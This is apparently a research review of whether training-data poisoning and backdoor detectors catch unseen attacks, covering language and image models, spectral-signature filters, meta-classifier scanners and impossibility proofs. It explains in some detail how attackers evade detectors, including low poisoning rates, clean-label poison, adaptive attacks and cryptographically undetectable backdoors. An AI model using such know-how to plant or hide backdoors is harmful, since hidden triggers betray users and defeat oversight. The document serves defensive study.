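# Do Detectors of Training Data Poisoning Catch Kinds of Attack They Never Saw?

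## What poisoning detectors do, and what counts as an unseen attack

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants altered examples in a model's training set so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Researchers have built many detectors for poisoned data, mostly with particular attacks in mind, but attackers can use others. This report is about whether these detectors also catch unseen kinds of attack.

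Detectors of training data poisoning do not dependably catch kinds of attack they never saw. They often recognise a new attack that closely resembles the ones used to design them, but many fail when it differs in kind or strength. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, in which detectors that did well in their own round of a competition mostly did worse on models from other rounds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned data that survived 11 defences that worked only on the data.

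### A poisoned sentiment classifier

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) separates indiscriminate poisoning, which raises a model's overall error rate, from targeted poisoning, which makes the model get chosen inputs wrong. Most detectors instead look for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style.

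In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a classifier on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative. To poison the training data, they took 100 negative reviews, inserted a trigger, which was an unrelated 15-word sentence about having watched the film, and changed the label to "positive". The resulting model classified 84.37% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 84.50% for a model trained on untouched data. When Dai and Chen put the trigger into new negative reviews, the model classified 95.47% of them as positive.

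Three measures describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 95.47%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, here 84.37%. A backdoor is hard to notice because someone who tests the model only on ordinary reviews sees nothing wrong. The success rate tends to rise with the poisoning rate. Dai and Chen's success rate was only 57.52% with a five-word trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

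Their attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the altered examples also get a wrong label. Anyone who read the 100 reviews would find scathing text labeled as positive. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps its correct label. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, ran both kinds on the same sentiment task, with a person's name as the trigger. Their dirty-label examples were negative sentences that mentioned the name and were labeled "positive". Their clean-label examples mentioned the name in sentences that really were positive, though often only barely. Because the labels in a clean-label attack are correct, human annotators miss the altered examples, the attack still works if the victim relabels the data, and a detector that looks for mismatches between content and label finds none.

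### Where detection happens

A defender can look for poison at three points. A dataset filter examines the training examples and flags suspicious ones. A model scanner checks a trained model for a backdoor. An input-level detector checks inputs while the model is in use and tries to block those that carry a trigger. *TED++* (2025) compares this kind of detector to a firewall.

Which of these a defender can use depends on what they have access to. A company that collects outside data and does its own training can filter the data first. Someone who downloads a finished model usually never sees its training data, and can only scan the model or watch its inputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give two practical advantages of scanners. Filters cannot catch a backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into the model's parameters, and input-level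 detection has to check every input, while a scan happens once.

### Reading the scores

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. An item can be a training example, a whole model (for a scanner) or a single input (for an input-level detector). TraceGuard, a filter for collections of images with text, flagged an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones over 19 attack configurations (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *TraceGuard*).

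Both rates depend on a threshold, the suspicion score above which the detector raises an alarm. A common way to set the threshold is to use only clean data. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which presents an input-level detector for language models, sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores of harmless inputs, so about 5% of harmless inputs should trigger an alarm. In its tests, the true positive rate was 99% or 100% and the false positive rate was between 5% and 8%.

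Many studies report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 97% for their model scanner. A detector with a high AUC can still fail in practice. If a new attack lowers the scores of all poisoned items, they may stay above the clean ones but fall below the threshold the defender fixed earlier. The harm from false positives also depends on the task. A rate of 5% is a nuisance for someone checking twenty models but a serious loss for someone cleaning a corpus of millions of examples.

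### What results on scanners can say about filters

Much of the evidence on unseen attacks comes from model scanners. TrojAI, the largest organised test, concentrated on them because many organisations get their models from third parties and can see little or none of the training data. Its initial scope did not include finding poisoned examples in a corpus. Most defences in the research literature also work after training. In an audit of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put the share at nearly 60% and found that defences which work only before training are rare.

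Like scanners, filters may rely on features peculiar to the attacks their designers used, and work less well when those features are absent. But the detection rates measured for scanners can't be applied to filters, because the tasks differ. Unlike a scanner, a filter has access to the poisoned data, but it must pick single examples out of a large and varied collection before anyone knows what the model will learn from them. To compare the two approaches, Xu and colleagues turned Spectral Signatures, a dataset filter, into a scanner by averaging its scores over the whole training set. Its AUC ranged from 50% or less on several tasks to 95.70% on film reviews, though they call the comparison unfair to a method with a different purpose.

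Some changes to an attack also affect only one type of detector. If an attacker trains a model for longer on the same poisoned data, the model changes but the data don't, so a filter that examines only the data will give the same result as before. But a lower poisoning rate can make detection harder for both types.

### Trained detectors and hand-designed tests

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks. These are usually meta-classifiers, which are model scanners trained on many clean and backdoored models. To build one, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, drawing the trigger for each backdoored model at random. They then gave every model the same ten queries and trained a small neural network to tell from the answers which models had a backdoor. They tuned the queries along with the network to make the two groups' answers differ as much as possible.

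Dataset filters can depend on attack examples too. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has already inspected a small number of training examples and confirmed some as clean and some as poisoned. Their filter then flags examples that resemble the confirmed poison. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples in every test with a triggerless attack. That is a good result for a defender who has caught part of an attack and wants to find the rest, but it is not evidence about other kinds of poison, because the confirmed examples came from the same attack as the ones still to find. Abad and colleagues note that defences applied before training often need poisoned data, which they say limits how well these defences generalise.

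Other detectors use a hand-designed test, which starts from an idea of what a backdoor must look like. The best-known test for scanners is trigger inversion: search for an input change that would act as a trigger, and call the model backdoored if a good one turns up. For text, in the form that Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give, the search looks for the string $t$ that minimises

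$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_{\text{target}}}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}(M(x\oplus t),\,y_{\text{target}})\big].$$

Here $x$ is a clean input whose true label $y$ differs from the suspected target label, and $M(x\oplus t)$ is the model's output when $t$ is combined with $x$. A low value means that $t$ causes the model to give most inputs the target label, as a trigger would. The defender repeats the search for each possible target label.

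Such a test isn't trained on attacks, but its assumption can still limit it to known ones. The formula assumes that the trigger sends every input to a single label, as does Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion scanner for images. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of about 90% for Neural Cleanse on handwritten-digit models with one target label. On models where the trigger moved each digit to the next one up, the AUC fell to 51.46%, barely better than chance.

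A filter's threshold, the suspicion score above which it flags an example, can also tie it to particular attacks. According to *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), the right threshold depends on the poisoning rate, the type of attack and the dataset, and two well-known filters, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, need an upper bound on the poisoning rate in advance. *ASSET* (2023) similarly criticizes filters that flag a fixed number of examples, because their performance is very sensitive to the estimate behind that number. For example, if a defender expects 500 poisoned examples and removes that many, but only 50 are poisoned, at least 450 of the removed examples will be clean.

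The strength of this tie varies between detectors. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes a detector for models that take both images and text. The paper calibrated the detector's threshold on one attack and applied it to others, and accuracy changed only marginally. TraceGuard uses each corpus to work out how much of it to remove, without being given the attack or the poisoning rate.

### Degrees of "unseen"

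An attack is unseen if it played no part in building, training or tuning the detector. Unseen attacks range from a slightly different patch of pixels to an attack designed by someone who has studied the detector's code. A claim that a detector "generalises to unseen attacks" therefore means little unless we know how the tested attacks differed from those used to develop the detector.

The mildest change is a new trigger of a known kind. Xu and colleagues trained their scanner on small square patches and on faint patterns spread over the whole image, then tested it on hearts, apples, watermarks and other shapes. The AUC stayed between 96.73% and 99.93% on handwritten digits and between 89.38% and 97.57% on CIFAR-10. These results are strong, but the test was fairly easy because the new shapes were between the two kinds of training trigger in size.

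Switching to a new kind of trigger, such as from a rare word to an unusual sentence structure, is a bigger change. A detector that searches for a trigger string may then have no string to find. Yan and colleagues compared three scanners on text models and found that word triggers were relatively easier to detect than triggers based on a natural sentence or a syntactic structure.

The attacker can also change the labelling rule. Xu and colleagues' scanner trained only on attacks with a single target, yet it had an AUC of at least 98.62% on all three datasets they tried against the attack that moves every class to the next. All of these attacks, in training and in testing, were dirty-label, so the experiment does not cover another change of labelling rule, from dirty to clean labels.

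An attack that uses the same trigger and labels can still be unfamiliar to a detector if the poisoning rate or the training schedule changes. Yan and colleagues kept the same trigger and varied how intensely the model learned from the poisoned data. On one hate speech dataset, this reduced the share of backdoored models that a meta-classifier caught from 100% to zero. Training harder than usual made backdoors more difficult to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and so did training more gently. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a deliberately low poisoning rate in its main tests, where all the scanners have unusually low detection rates. At a rate of 10%, one existing scanner caught 98% of models with one stealthy backdoor and 66% of models with another, much more than in the main tests.

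Testing a detector on a new dataset or architecture changes the model but not the attack. Xu and colleagues trained their scanner on five of six network designs and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each design. The AUC ranged from 81.25% to 89.84%, lower than in most of their other tests, though they also used fewer training models per design. Moving between types of data is harder still. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language and took significant work to adapt.

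The hardest case is the adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it. When Xu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of their scanner, the attacker's models always evaded it. They then drew part of the scanner at random for each use, so that the attacker could not know it in advance, and the AUC recovered to between 75.60% and 97.27%. Li and colleagues also report attacks that TraceGuard fails to detect once the attacker knows how it works. Only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' audit came with any test against an adaptive attacker.

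A detector can also fail on an attack that the defender already knows. Draganov and colleagues found that even someone who knew exactly how their poison had entered the dataset could not filter it out. So when a detector misses an unseen attack, the miss may have little to do with the attack being unseen. To find out, a study must also test the detector on the same attack after the detector's designers have had a chance to prepare for it.

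## What theory says about catching every attack

When a detector misses a new attack, its designers may be able to fix the problem, or the attack may be one that no detector could find. Theory helps distinguish these cases. No detector can catch every possible attack unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attacker. Detectors can still work well where their assumptions hold. A short calculation shows what the spectral signatures filter assumes.

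### How spectral signatures work

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that works in feature space, meaning on the vectors of internal activations by which a network represents its inputs. They reasoned that a trigger is a strong clue to the label the attacker chose, so a network trained on the poisoned data will learn to represent the trigger strongly. The poisoned images should then lie apart from the clean images with the same label. The filter has five steps:

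1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label, and record the network's activation vector for each from one of its later layers.
3. Subtract the average vector from each of them, so that the group is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most, and score each example by the square of its distance from the centre along that direction.
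5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every label, and train a new network on what is left.

Example $i$ gets the score $\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, where $R(x_i)$ is its activation vector, $\bar R$ is the average activation vector for its class and $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. The filter removes 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples from each class.

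Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small coloured mark and the wrong label. In one test with 500 poisoned images labelled "cat", the filter removed all 500, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to zero after retraining. In the worst case in their main experiments, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images in the "bird" class. The retrained network still misclassified only 2% of images with the mark, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter failed when applied to raw pixels, because ordinary images differ too much from each other for the poisoned ones to stand out.

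Activation clustering starts from a similar idea. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen et al., 2018) points out that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a clean cat by its cat features, but it classifies a poisoned car as a cat because of the trigger. The filter reduces the last hidden layer's activations to fewer dimensions and splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison, so the defender needs another test to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One option is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Subtle triggers can leave the poisoned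 and clean activations too close together for this to work.

### When the poison stands out

Suppose that an attacker has poisoned a share $e$ of one class. The clean vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the poisoned vectors have mean $\mu+d$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$, so $d$ is the shift that the trigger causes. The mean of the whole class is $\mu+ed$. Measured from there, the clean vectors lie on average at $-ed$ and the poisoned ones at $(1-e)d$. The covariance of the class is therefore

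$$\Sigma=(1-e)\Sigma_c+e\Sigma_p+\big[(1-e)e^2+e(1-e)^2\big]dd^{\top}=(1-e)\Sigma_c+e\Sigma_p+e(1-e)\,dd^{\top}.$$

The last term comes from the gap between the two groups. It raises the variance along $d$ by $e(1-e)\|d\|^2$ and leaves the variance at right angles to $d$ unchanged. The filter scores examples only along the direction of greatest variance, so it finds the poison when this increase is large enough to make $d$ that direction.

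As an example, let both groups have variance 1 along $d$ and a variance of at most 2 in any direction at right angles to it. The poison then has to raise the variance along $d$ above 2:

| Size of the shift | Poisoned share of the class | Variance along the shift | Largest variance elsewhere | Does the poison dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1% | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 2 | No |
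| 2 | 10% | 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 | 2 | No |

With a shift of 5, the attacker avoids the filter by keeping the poisoned share below about 4.2%. At a share of 1%, the poison would dominate only with a shift of more than 10. When it doesn't dominate, the filter scores examples along a direction in which poisoned and clean vectors look alike, so if 1% of the class is poisoned, only about 1% of the examples it removes will be poisoned.

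The poison in the second row of the table is easy to separate from the clean data because it lies five standard deviations away. If the vectors follow a bell curve, a cut halfway between the two groups would catch more than 99% of the poison and remove fewer than 1% of the clean examples. The filter misses the poison because it searches in the wrong direction. A defender who had seen the attack before could look along $d$ and catch it, so in this case the filter fails because the attack is unseen.

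Tran and colleagues also prove that the filter works under a stricter condition. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and

$$\|d\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{e},$$

then some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance misplaces less than a share $e$ of each group. The proof first shows that such a large shift forces the direction of greatest variance to point largely along $d$. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that the two groups barely overlap. In the example, where $\sigma^2=2$, the guarantee needs a shift of about 11 at a share of 10% and about 35 at a share of 1%. Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constants, and the filter can succeed with much smaller shifts. But on either condition, poison that is a hundred times rarer needs a shift roughly ten times as large.

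The attacks in their experiments met the easier condition. Adding poisoned images of cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

Attackers can succeed with little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the filter to models of program code, reports attacks with a success rate of 100% even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Attackers can also make the shift smaller by using poison that resembles the class it joins. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images carried correct labels and no visible trigger, spectral signatures found none of them in most of the class pairs tested.

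### A proof that no detector can catch everything

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that for data such as images, no detector can work against every attack. A better filter might search in many directions or use some other kind of evidence, but this limit would still apply.

They treat detection as a guessing game that starts with the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, all $N$ training examples come from a clean distribution $P_0$. If it lands tails, each example has a probability $\gamma$ of coming from a backdoor distribution $P_b$ instead. The defender has to say which way the coin fell. The error $\alpha$ is the probability of a wrong answer, which is one half for random guessing.

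The defender in this game knows everything except $P_b$, including the whole training set and the exact $P_0$. Real detectors have less information. A filter has at most a sample of clean data to compare with, and a model scanner has only the trained model and perhaps some clean data. Anything that is impossible for the defender in the game is therefore impossible for them too.

The poison also has to differ greatly from the clean data. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Pichler and colleagues require a distance of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ can be as small as 0.001.

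Their theorem depends on $|\mathcal X|$, the number of different examples that could possibly occur. If this number is infinite and $\beta$ is above zero, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, a detector can keep its error down to $\alpha$ in every case only if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

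For large $|\mathcal X|$, the right-hand side is roughly $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal X|\log(1/2\alpha)}$.

In a small case that illustrates the proof, clean data is drawn from a million equally likely examples. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them at random and draws all the poison from that list. The poison is very different from the clean data, since 99.9% of the possible examples never occur in it. But to someone without the list, each poisoned example looks like an ordinary random draw. The only clue is that draws from a short list start to repeat sooner. Ten draws from a list of 1,000 contain a repeat only about 4% of the time, so a defender who sees ten poisoned examples can almost never tell them from clean data. The number of draws needed before repeats become likely grows with the square root of the list's length, and for images the list can be enormously long.

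Detection is hard here only because the defender doesn't know the attack. A defender with the list could detect the poisoning easily, because about one example in 1,000 would be on the list in clean data, compared with about one in ten if a tenth of the data were poisoned.

For an error of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, the bound is $10^{942}$ training examples for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only in the tens. Pichler and colleagues extend the result to detectors that judge a single example and conclude that designing a detector for all attacks is "an exercise in futility".

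They also show that universal detection works when there are few possible examples. The defender counts how often each one occurs and raises the alarm if the frequencies are too far from the clean ones. This keeps the error below $\alpha$ whenever

$$\alpha>2|\mathcal X|\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal X|^2}\right).$$

Even this requires about 26,500 training examples by the formula when there are ten possible examples, a tenth of the data is poisoned and the error is 0.1.

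The impossibility theorem has two weaknesses as a description of real attacks. Its proof uses clean data in which every possible example is equally likely. For images, that would mean a dataset made almost entirely of random static, whereas real photographs have structure that a filter can use. The theorem also doesn't require the poison to produce a working backdoor.

Pichler and colleagues partly answer the second point with a toy example. The data are points in a plane, in two classes, and the detector projects them onto one line and checks whether the projected values have the right distribution. An attacker who knows the line can flip labels and move points so that this distribution stays the same. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the detector raised no alarm, although the poison had changed the boundary that a classifier would learn. This detector is weak and, like spectral signatures,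 checks only one direction. The example gives a working attack on that detector, but the theorem's claim about all detectors still rests on the artificial data.

Another of their results assumes that only certain clean and poisoned distributions can occur, and that a defender can learn from clean examples alone to recognise datasets that don't belong. Under these assumptions, a defender with enough clean examples does almost as well as one who knows the attack. So a defender may not need to know the attack if the range of possible data is narrow enough.

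### Triggers that are ordinary features

Real defenders don't know the distribution of their clean data, which gives the attacker another way to hide. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender who makes no assumptions can't tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. However, a collection that nobody has tampered with might also contain many cats in hats. A filter that has only the images and labels has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

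An attacker may not need to touch the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes models trained on unpoisoned ImageNet towards the class "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10 a pair of antlers does the same for "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests activation clustering on triggers of this kind in unattacked models. The silhouette scores of image sets with triggered images overlapped with those of clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggered images.

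This argument rests on examples rather than a proof. The hats were pasted on, so a filter might detect the editing, although Khaddaj and colleagues point out that more careful editing could make the pictures look unmodified even to a person. The argument also applies only to a defender who has nothing but the dataset. A defender who knew that all the cats in hats came from one unfamiliar website would have reason to suspect them.

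If assumptions are unavoidable, existing defences must already make some. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds, and each can fail:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need this, and an attacker who knows it can design poison that stays mixed in with the clean data.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as being small. Neural Cleanse makes this assumption, and a hat violates it.
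- Poisoned examples don't help the model to classify clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this, because its labels are correct.
- Every feature that the model needs appears in more clean examples than the attacker can poison. In real datasets, many useful features are rare.

They then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ such examples are in the training set. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more, $s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, while grass is a weak one because more pictures with grass make little difference. They measured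 these quantities for a simple attack by putting a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelling them, and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success. The attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect on the model, which is what makes a feature strong. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, anyone could use it as a better backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should single out the weaker one. But a defender may well have a reason, because an attack can do harm without being the strongest feature, and the defence shouldn't delete a natural feature that the model needs. Every dataset also has a strongest feature, so a filter built on this assumption has something to flag even when there is no poison.

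### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Cryptography gives a stronger impossibility result, for a more powerful attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that trains a model for a customer and wants to keep secret control over it. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

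One construction uses a backdoor that activates only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the company's secret key. A customer who can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs would have to forge a signature to activate it. A second construction stays undetectable even if the customer can inspect all the model's parameters, but it covers a narrower type of model, which learns from randomly chosen features. The company replaces the random numbers used in training with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient test can distinguish these from ordinary random numbers, or the finished model from a clean one. The company can then change the output for any input by altering the input slightly.

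In these attacks, the company controls the training process and can leave the data unchanged, so a dataset filter would have nothing to detect. The attacks limit what model scanners can achieve, but they don't show that someone who can only add examples to a dataset could evade scanners in the same way.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one large group of poisoning attacks can't have this kind of protection. The proof covers attacks in which the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, as in ordinary dirty-label attacks. Suppose that training on 1,000 labelled examples is enough to teach the model the rule. Then a defender who has 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the rule. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing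 a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

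This result is of limited help with unseen attacks. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule once the defender has examples correctly labelled as having or lacking the trigger. It doesn't provide a way to notice that the data contains a backdoor or to find the first examples. It also doesn't cover an attacker who uses the secret to design the poisoned inputs themselves.

### What a defender can guarantee

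However, some defences do come with proofs. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset filter, Randomized Probability Perturbation, as certified. The filter relies on the idea that a trigger is a very robust signal, so adding noise to a poisoned image should change a model's prediction only slightly.

The defender first trains a preliminary model on the untrusted data. The filter then adds random noise to each image three times, each time recording the largest change in the probability of any class. The average of these changes is the image's score, and a low score is suspicious. To set the threshold, the defender scores 100 images known to be clean and picks a low score, usually the sixth lowest. The filter flags every training image that scores at or below the threshold.

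One of RPP's guarantees limits false positives. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the 100 known clean ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it has about a 6% chance of landing among the lowest six. This holds for any attack, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the 100 images.

In a check on held-out clean images from CIFAR-10, the rates stayed within the bound, but on the training data that RPP is meant to clean, they reached 36.6% in one test. This seems to be partly because the known clean images didn't match the training data. Lin and colleagues designed RPP for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others, up to 200 times larger in their tests. When they gave the clean images the same imbalance as the training data, the rates were between 0.5% and 13.7% for BadNets, a simple attack with a fixed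 pattern as its trigger, but still reached 23.0% for other attacks. Another likely reason is that the model has already trained on the images it is judging, which can make its predictions for them unusually stable.

RPP's other guarantee is about catching poison, and here the proof supports less than the paper claims. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the attacker's target class for a triggered image, and let $b$ be an upper limit on how often the model chooses that class for the same image with noise but no trigger. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Lin and colleagues assume that noise always lowers the probability of the target class, which held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images they checked. They then prove that

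$$\text{score}\ \ge\ p-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(b)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They conclude that RPP is guaranteed to detect triggers above a certain size. But RPP flags low scores, and the inequality only shows that a score can't be too low.

With $p=0.99$, $b=0.05$, $\sigma=1$ and a threshold of 0.5, the inequality puts the score for a trigger of size 1 at 0.73 or more, so RPP is certain to miss it. For a trigger of size 3, the score must be at least 0.08, so it could be on either side of the threshold. The proof therefore gives a size below which RPP can't catch a trigger, but it doesn't show that RPP will catch larger ones.

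Used as an ordinary filter without a guarantee, RPP caught between 89.0% and 98.8% of the poison from ten types of attack on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, with false positive rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. When one class was 200 times the size of the others, it caught between 41.5% and 83.3%. Lin and colleagues limit their claims to attacks with one trigger and one target class, and they don't claim security against every attacker who adapts to the filter. The scores are meaningful only if the preliminary model has learned the backdoor.

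Some defences that don't try to find the poison offer guarantees that cover unseen attacks. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. With 50 models, an attacker who changes nine examples can change at most nine votes, which narrows a lead by at most 18. Any prediction with a larger lead stays the same, whatever the attacker did to those nine examples.

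Lin and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and nine of the 50,000 labels altered. It could certify a correct answer for only 56.2% of test images when the classes were of equal size, and for 14.8% at the greatest imbalance. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to the importance of rare features. A model that no small group of examples can influence will also fail to learn from small groups of honest examples.

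### What the impossibility results mean in practice

The impossibility results are about the worst case. One attack that gets past a detector is enough to prove that the detector isn't universal. A filter could catch every published attack and still be subject to Pichler and colleagues' theorem. They accept that detection can work in specific settings, and their theorem doesn't estimate how often detectors will fail on the attacks that people actually use.

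Defenders can't get around the theorem by running many detectors at once, because a set of detectors with a rule for combining their outputs is itself a detector. A combination may still help, because poison that spectral signatures miss may be detectable when noise is added, and an attacker who has to evade both tests has fewer options.

The general proof leaves out a further limit on real attackers. They need a small number of poisoned examples to change the model's behaviour reliably, and this may force them to leave some trace. Tran and colleagues hoped that spectral signatures were such a trace and called them a barrier to designing new attacks, but later attacks got past it. Every effective attack may still leave some other kind of trace, but none of these results proves it.

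The most useful questions for someone choosing a detector are what it assumes and how easily an attacker could violate that assumption. An attacker can evade spectral signatures by using less poison, or poison that looks more like its class. The variety of attacks in a test therefore matters more than the number. Twenty attacks that all produce a large shift in feature space test a filter in much the same way. To learn whether a filter can handle new kinds of attack, researchers have to include some that break the assumption it depends on.

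## Experiments that train a detector on some attacks and test it on others

The most direct way to test how a detector handles unseen attacks is to train it on some attacks and test it on others. Most experiments of this kind use model scanners. Scanners trained on a wide range of attacks usually recognise a new attack that resembles one of them, but scanners trained on a single kind often miss other kinds. A change of network architecture or training settings can reduce detection as much as a new trigger can.

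### How MNTD learns to recognise backdoors

The meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), is a small neural network that scores a model's answers to ten tuned queries. It learns from 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, which the defender trains on a small clean dataset for the same task as the suspect model. In most tests, the defender had 2% of the standard training data and the attacker had 50%. For each backdoored model, the defender randomly picks a trigger, a target label and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%.

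All the triggers follow one formula. It turns a clean input $x$ into

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is a random pattern, and $\alpha$ is the trigger's transparency. For images, the mask is usually a square between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels. In a fifth of cases, it covers the whole image and the pattern is faint. The formula can produce an enormous number of triggers, but each is a fixed pattern in a fixed place, and every input with that trigger is assigned the same target label.

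The defender's practice models are inaccurate because they are trained on little data. On CIFAR-10 they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models MNTD was tested on. MNTD still detected backdoors in the more accurate models, with an AUC of 92% for small patches and 95% for whole-image patterns.

Xu and colleagues also built a version of MNTD that learned only from clean models and flagged anything unusual. Because it trained on no attacks, it couldn't become tied to particular ones, but it was unreliable. Its AUC was almost 100% for one attack on electricity-use records and 50% or less for whole-image triggers on handwritten digits. Much of MNTD's ability therefore comes from its examples of attacks, so the choice of examples is important.

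### How new the unseen attacks were

In each of MNTD's held-out tests, one thing changed and much stayed familiar:

| New in the test | Familiar from training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger shapes, such as hearts and watermarks | Fixed pixel patterns, one target label | 96.7–99.9% on digits, 89.4–97.6% on CIFAR-10 |
| A labelling rule that moves every class to the next | Fixed patterns | 98.6–100% |
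| Backdoors that don't come from poisoned training data | Small patches | 92.8–99.99% |
| Network architecture | The full range of random triggers | 81.3–89.8% |
| Source of the defender's clean data | Triggers and architecture | 83.4–99.6% |

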